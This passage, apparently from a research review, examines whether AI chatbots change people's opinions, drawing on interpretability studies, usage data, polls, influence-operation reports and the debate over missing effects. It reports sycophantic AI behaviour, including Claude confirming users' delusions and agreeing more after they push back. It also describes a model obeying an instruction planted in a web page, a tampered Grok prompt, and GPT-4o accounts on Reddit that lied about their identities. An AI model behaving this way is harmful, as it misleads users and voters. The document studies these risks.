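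This is much stronger evidence about mechanism than a probe provides, because the researchers intervened at each step. But it explains how text changes a model's answer, and people don't have attention heads, so it doesn't show that chatbots persuade people by repeating key words. It is relevant to users indirectly, because a manipulated assistant could pass on bad information. When the researchers planted an instruction in a web page telling the model to favour that page, the same kind of mechanism led it to do so. This doesn't tell us whether a user would believe what the assistant said.

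### From the model's activations to a person's opinion

Activations could predict persuasion only if the model represents something relevant, this representation affects its reply, and the reply affects the person. The studies in this section test the first condition and sometimes the second, but none measures whether a conversation with a model changed someone's attitude. The charity dialogues come closest because they include real decisions to donate, but no language model did the persuading in them.

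The labels make it harder to link a probe's output to changes in people. A probe trained on GPT-5's labels of which replies are sycophantic learns to reproduce GPT-5's judgment. Baez and colleagues checked 100 of these labels and found that a person agreed with 88%. That is reasonable for detecting sycophancy, but it doesn't show that sycophancy persuades people. Even a perfect detector of manipulation could give higher scores to less persuasive replies, since Akbulut and colleagues found that appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs.

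A study could join the two kinds of evidence in two stages. In the first, people would discuss a policy with an open model while the researchers saved its activations. They would rate the policy before the conversation, straight after it and a month later. The probe should score only the model's messages, using activations from before the person's first reply. Otherwise its predictions could rely on the person's own words, such as "good point". The researchers would then test whether the score predicted a person's change in opinion better than her starting opinion and a text-only classifier did. If the true correlation between score and change were 0.1, they would need about 800 people to have a good chance of detecting it. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) addresses the human half of this problem by trying to predict belief change from manipulative conversations.

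A correlation would not show that the internal feature caused the change, since a model may respond differently to people who are already easy to persuade. In the second stage, the researchers would therefore randomly assign people to a model steered along the probe's direction, a model steered by the same amount in a random direction, or an unsteered model. If the first model changed people's attitudes more than the other two did, that would indicate that the feature affects people's attitudes as well as the model's text.

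Kirk and colleagues' policy debates already provide much of the data needed for the first stage, including ratings from before and after each debate. If the transcripts and steering settings are available, researchers could run the transcripts through the model again with the same settings to recover the activations, then test whether any probe predicts who changed their mind.

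## Observation of deployed chatbots

Nearly everyone in the experiments knew they were taking part in research. Evidence from ordinary life comes from company records of what people ask chatbots and from polls about how people use them. These sources show how often a chatbot has a chance to influence someone and, in some cases, how it behaves when it has that chance, but they are much weaker evidence of whether anyone changed.

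### How often people bring up politics

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations with Claude from one week. The company used a tool in which Claude answers a question about each conversation and staff see only the totals. The table shows the US results and what they would be if the same rates held for a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day.

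| Subject | Share of conversations | Number in 250,000 | Number in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% | 14,375 | 5,750,000 |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% | 1,275 | 510,000 |
| Whom or what to vote for | 0.01% | 25 | 10,000 |
| Requests that broke Anthropic's election rules | 0.002% | 5 | 2,000 |

Even rare requests can therefore come from thousands of people a day. The smallest rates are also uncertain. The sample had only about 25 requests for voting advice, so chance alone could make that rate 40% too high or too low.

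The rates rose sharply as the election approached. On Election Day, about 10% of US conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. They were much more likely to ask for help deciding in low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Voters tend to have weaker views on these, so an answer could more easily change their choice. A reader of the newsletter Free Systems similarly argued in a comment that people ask about things they are unsure of, so information they seek out may affect them more than information a researcher gives them.

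Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* used a different dataset from Anthropic and a narrower definition of politics. It found that politics made up about half a percent of US conversations, about as much as home furnishing. Only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. That is about 0.015% of all conversations, close to Anthropic's 0.01%.

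Political use looks far more common in polls. In a September survey of 2,140 American adults by the polling centre AP-NORC, 21% said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, and 10% to decide whom to vote for (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In an October Pew survey of 5,273 adults, 8% said they use chatbots for election information (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). Part of the gap between the polls must come from the wording, since AP-NORC's question included people who only planned to use AI.

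One adult in ten and one conversation in 10,000 are easier to reconcile than they look, because a person who asks a chatbot how to vote may have hundreds of other conversations with it that year. If a typical user has 500 conversations a year and one conversation in 10,000 is a request for voting advice, about one user in 20 makes such a request each year.

McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots sometimes recommend candidates. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat named Taylor who wanted to keep a Republican out of the final round of the Los Angeles mayoral election. Claude at first declined to recommend anyone. When she asked for progressive voter guides and strategic options, it advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over another candidate, Nithya Raman. Taylor was already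 torn between the two and already wanted to keep a Republican out. If she followed the advice, Claude may have changed her vote without changing what she wanted, or she may have chosen Bass anyway.

### When the chatbot raises the subject

A chatbot can also bring up politics unprompted, as Grok did on 14 May 2025 when it made claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa, the unfounded theory that white farmers there are victims of an organised killing campaign. Its developer, xAI, said about a day later that someone had changed the bot's hidden instructions without authorisation, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company started publishing those instructions and promised to review changes more strictly.

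Users noticed this within hours because the replies had nothing to do with the posts they answered, many people received similar ones, and anyone on the social network X could read them. The covert chatbot in Velez and colleagues' trial gave hardly any of these clues, because it argued in private and only when the conversation was already close to the topic it was arguing about.

Publishing a chatbot's instructions helps guard against a repeat of the Grok episode, but it would not reveal a slant that came from training or from steering the model's activations. There is also no estimate of how much Grok's replies persuaded people, because nobody appears to have surveyed readers before and after they saw the replies.

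### Personal advice and deference

People asked Claude for personal advice about 600 times as often as they asked it for voting advice, according to Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). About 6% of roughly 639,000 conversations, each from a different user, were requests for advice about what the person should do. Three-quarters of these requests were about health, careers, relationships or personal finance.

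Another copy of Claude judged Claude to be sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they did not. So in many of these conversations, the user seems to have influenced the chatbot first. Someone who objects to an answer and gets a more agreeable one may become more confident in their original view, as people did in some of the sycophancy experiments.

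Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for more serious problems in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They searched for three ways a conversation could lead a person to false beliefs, or to judgments or actions that did not fit her values. They called this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows a person's values or what she did next.

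A small model first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" and checked the moderate and severe cases for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user who came back and expressed regret.

| Type | What a severe case looks like | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The chatbot confirms a delusion or supplies made-up information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
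| Distorted value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the chatbot | 0.01% to 0.076% | None found |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many personal decisions | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% |

At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 conversations a day. The problems were concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one type, compared with under 1% of those on software development. Software development made up about 40% of all use, so a chatbot with fewer programmers among its users could have a higher overall rate than Claude.

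In the worst cases, users already suspected that relatives or government agencies were following them. Claude treated coincidences and technical glitches as proof, with replies such as "CONFIRMED", and the story grew over dozens of messages. Other users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word and advise when to send them, and some later regretted it. Beliefs most often became distorted because Claude agreed with the user, and less often because it invented information.

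These rates depend on the model's ratings. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, and a moderate case rated severe would still count as agreement. The count of severe cases is therefore less reliable than the agreement figure suggests. The method also misses some cases, because the first step discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept, and people who act on bad advice may never mention it to the chatbot again.

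Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgments, the type of distortion closest to a change in preference. This is only mildly reassuring, because the researchers relied on signs such as regret, and a person whose values had really shifted would have no reason to regret following them. The confirmed cases of distorted action mostly involve people who got a chatbot to act for them and later decided that the result was not what they wanted, which is different from a change in preference.

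The researchers also examined conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common, especially after May 2025, and users gave them a thumbs up more often than average. This fits the theoretical worry about training on approval. But the users who rate conversations are self-selected, and that group may have changed during the year. Some users may also like handing over decisions.

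### Influence campaigns written with AI

Governments and political operatives have been using chatbots to write propaganda for years, and developers publish accounts of the operations they catch. *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, an essay by Tadepalli (2026), cites OpenAI's first such account, which covered five operations. OpenAI rated none of them above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for posts that stay within one community on one platform, to 6, for campaigns that provoke a policy response or violence. Many of the operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

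Later accounts suggest that the main constraint is getting content in front of people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that a campaign's engagement appeared to depend more on the popularity of the accounts posting the content than on the use of AI to write it. In a romance scam described in the same report, targeted adverts seem to have brought in many of the victims.

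Operators still attempt influence campaigns. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably from China, that the company banned. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) devotes about 40 pages to influence operations. The company chose cases that were notable or new, so they can't show how common such campaigns are or how well a typical one works.

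Reach is also easier to measure than persuasion. Views and shares can be counted, and a small audience does limit the harm. But Software Plaza's *Claude AI exploited in global influence campaign using 100+ fake political personas* describes a campaign-for-hire in which fake accounts built relationships slowly instead of trying to go viral. Anthropic's researchers considered this approach harder to detect and potentially more effective. It is plausible that it's harder to detect, but its greater effectiveness is a guess, since nobody measured what the targets came to believe. Developers also see only operations that use their own models, so they would miss any that use a model anyone can download.

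### The dispute over missing effects

AI has out-persuaded expert humans in experiments, and campaigns have had access to it for several years. Tadepalli argues that if this ability worked outside the laboratory, someone should have noticed by now, and uses the 2026 midterms as the main test. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of this, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. If the adverts had produced a late swing, the polls should have underestimated the Republicans instead.

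This is a weak test of what chatbots can do, because the experiments found strong effects from conversations and this case involved adverts made with AI. Polls can also be wrong for many reasons, such as misjudging who will turn out. An error of four points could easily hide a one-point gain for Republicans, who might have lost by more without the adverts.

Tadepalli's figures on chatbots that canvass by text message are more informative. In one campaign, only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed in contact with the chatbot for an hour or more. At that rate, 17,000 out of a million targeted voters would reply. If all of them had conversations as persuasive as those in the US election trial, which shifted voting intentions by about 3 percentage points, the campaign would gain about 500 votes, and fewer if the effect faded before polling day.

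Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also sees attention as the main obstacle. The essay cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and others that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. This would save a campaign a useful quarter to a half of the cost. The saving is not larger because getting people to start a conversation is still expensive, even though a model can talk to millions of them at once very cheaply.

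In one covert study, researchers from Zurich used GPT-4o to post on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views, and so are already paying attention. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reports that the AI accounts did better than about 98% of real users at changing minds. They also lied freely, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. This is the best evidence in the dispute that laboratory results can carry over to a natural setting. But everyone who posts on that forum has asked to hear opposing arguments, which most voters have not done. Linch still gives more weight to the lack of visible effects elsewhere, and guesses that AI is currently somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in the broad sense.

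One reply to the sceptics is that slow or scattered influence would not show up in the places they looked. Suppose a fifth of American adults use one chatbot, and it quietly argues for one side for two months. If it moved its users by 1 percentage point, the uncertain estimate from Velez and colleagues' trial, the national result would change by 0.2 points. No poll could detect that. It could decide a very close race, but it would hardly count as the superhuman persuasion that Tadepalli was looking for.

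Commercial influence is a bigger gap in the sceptics' case. Tadepalli deliberately limits the argument to politics and social media. If a company steered real customers the way Salvi and colleagues' chatbot steered readers towards sponsored books, the change would appear in the company's sales figures, which outsiders can't see.

Chatbot use is also growing, so past elections may be a poor guide. AP-NORC (2026) found that the share of American adults who use chatbots daily rose from 6% in 2024 to 11% in 2026. In Pew's figures, quoted in States United's *AI and Elections*, roughly a quarter use them daily and about half use them at all, up from a third in 2024. The two polls give different levels of use, but both show it rising. More use gives chatbots more chances to persuade people, although it would shift public opinion only if their answers leaned the same way.

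The sceptics have the stronger argument about unsolicited political messages. Few people respond to these messages, which explains the missing effects, so there is no need to doubt the experiments. The sceptics' evidence has little bearing on advice that people ask for, such as advice about a judicial race or a purchase.

### What conversation records can't show

Outside researchers can't determine whether deployed chatbots change what people want because companies hold most of the data. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups design their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. The groups could publish findings that embarrassed the company, but they saw only totals, not the conversations. They also could not easily check whether Claude had interpreted their questions as intended, and some questions that worked on a public dataset gave misleading results on Anthropic's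 data. None of the groups studied whether users changed their opinions.

Full access to the records would not have solved the main problem, which is that they don't show what the same people would have done without the chatbot. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about a ballot measure and 600 of them vote for it, while the electorate as a whole splits evenly. The chatbot may have won over 100 people. It may have had no net effect, if those who asked were younger than average and 600 of them would have voted yes anyway. Or it may have put 50 people off, if 650 would otherwise have supported the measure. The records would look the same in all three cases.

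Tracking what happens within a conversation doesn't solve this problem. One of the outside groups, from Oxford, found that users were more positive when Claude was warmer, but cheerful users may bring out a warmer Claude. In its study of personal guidance, Anthropic likewise acknowledges that it can't answer "did Claude change anyone's mind" from transcripts, and proposes interviewing people after they receive advice. These interviews would show what people did next, but researchers would still need to compare them with similar people who had not received the advice.

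Events sometimes provide such a comparison. Free Systems found that the share of political conversations rose by about 20% in states with primaries in May. Other states serve as a rough control group, so this is decent evidence that elections lead people to ask about politics, though not that the answers affect them. The release of a new model could allow a similar comparison if some users received it earlier than others. Sharma and colleagues noticed that harmful patterns increased around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but they could not separate the new models' effect from changes in who was giving feedback.

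A company could get better evidence by randomly assigning consenting users to different versions of its chatbot and surveying them months later. Companies already run randomised tests on live users, as Han and colleagues did to see which version received more hearts. Adding questions about opinions and purchases would be technically easy, but the company would have to be willing to publish the answers.
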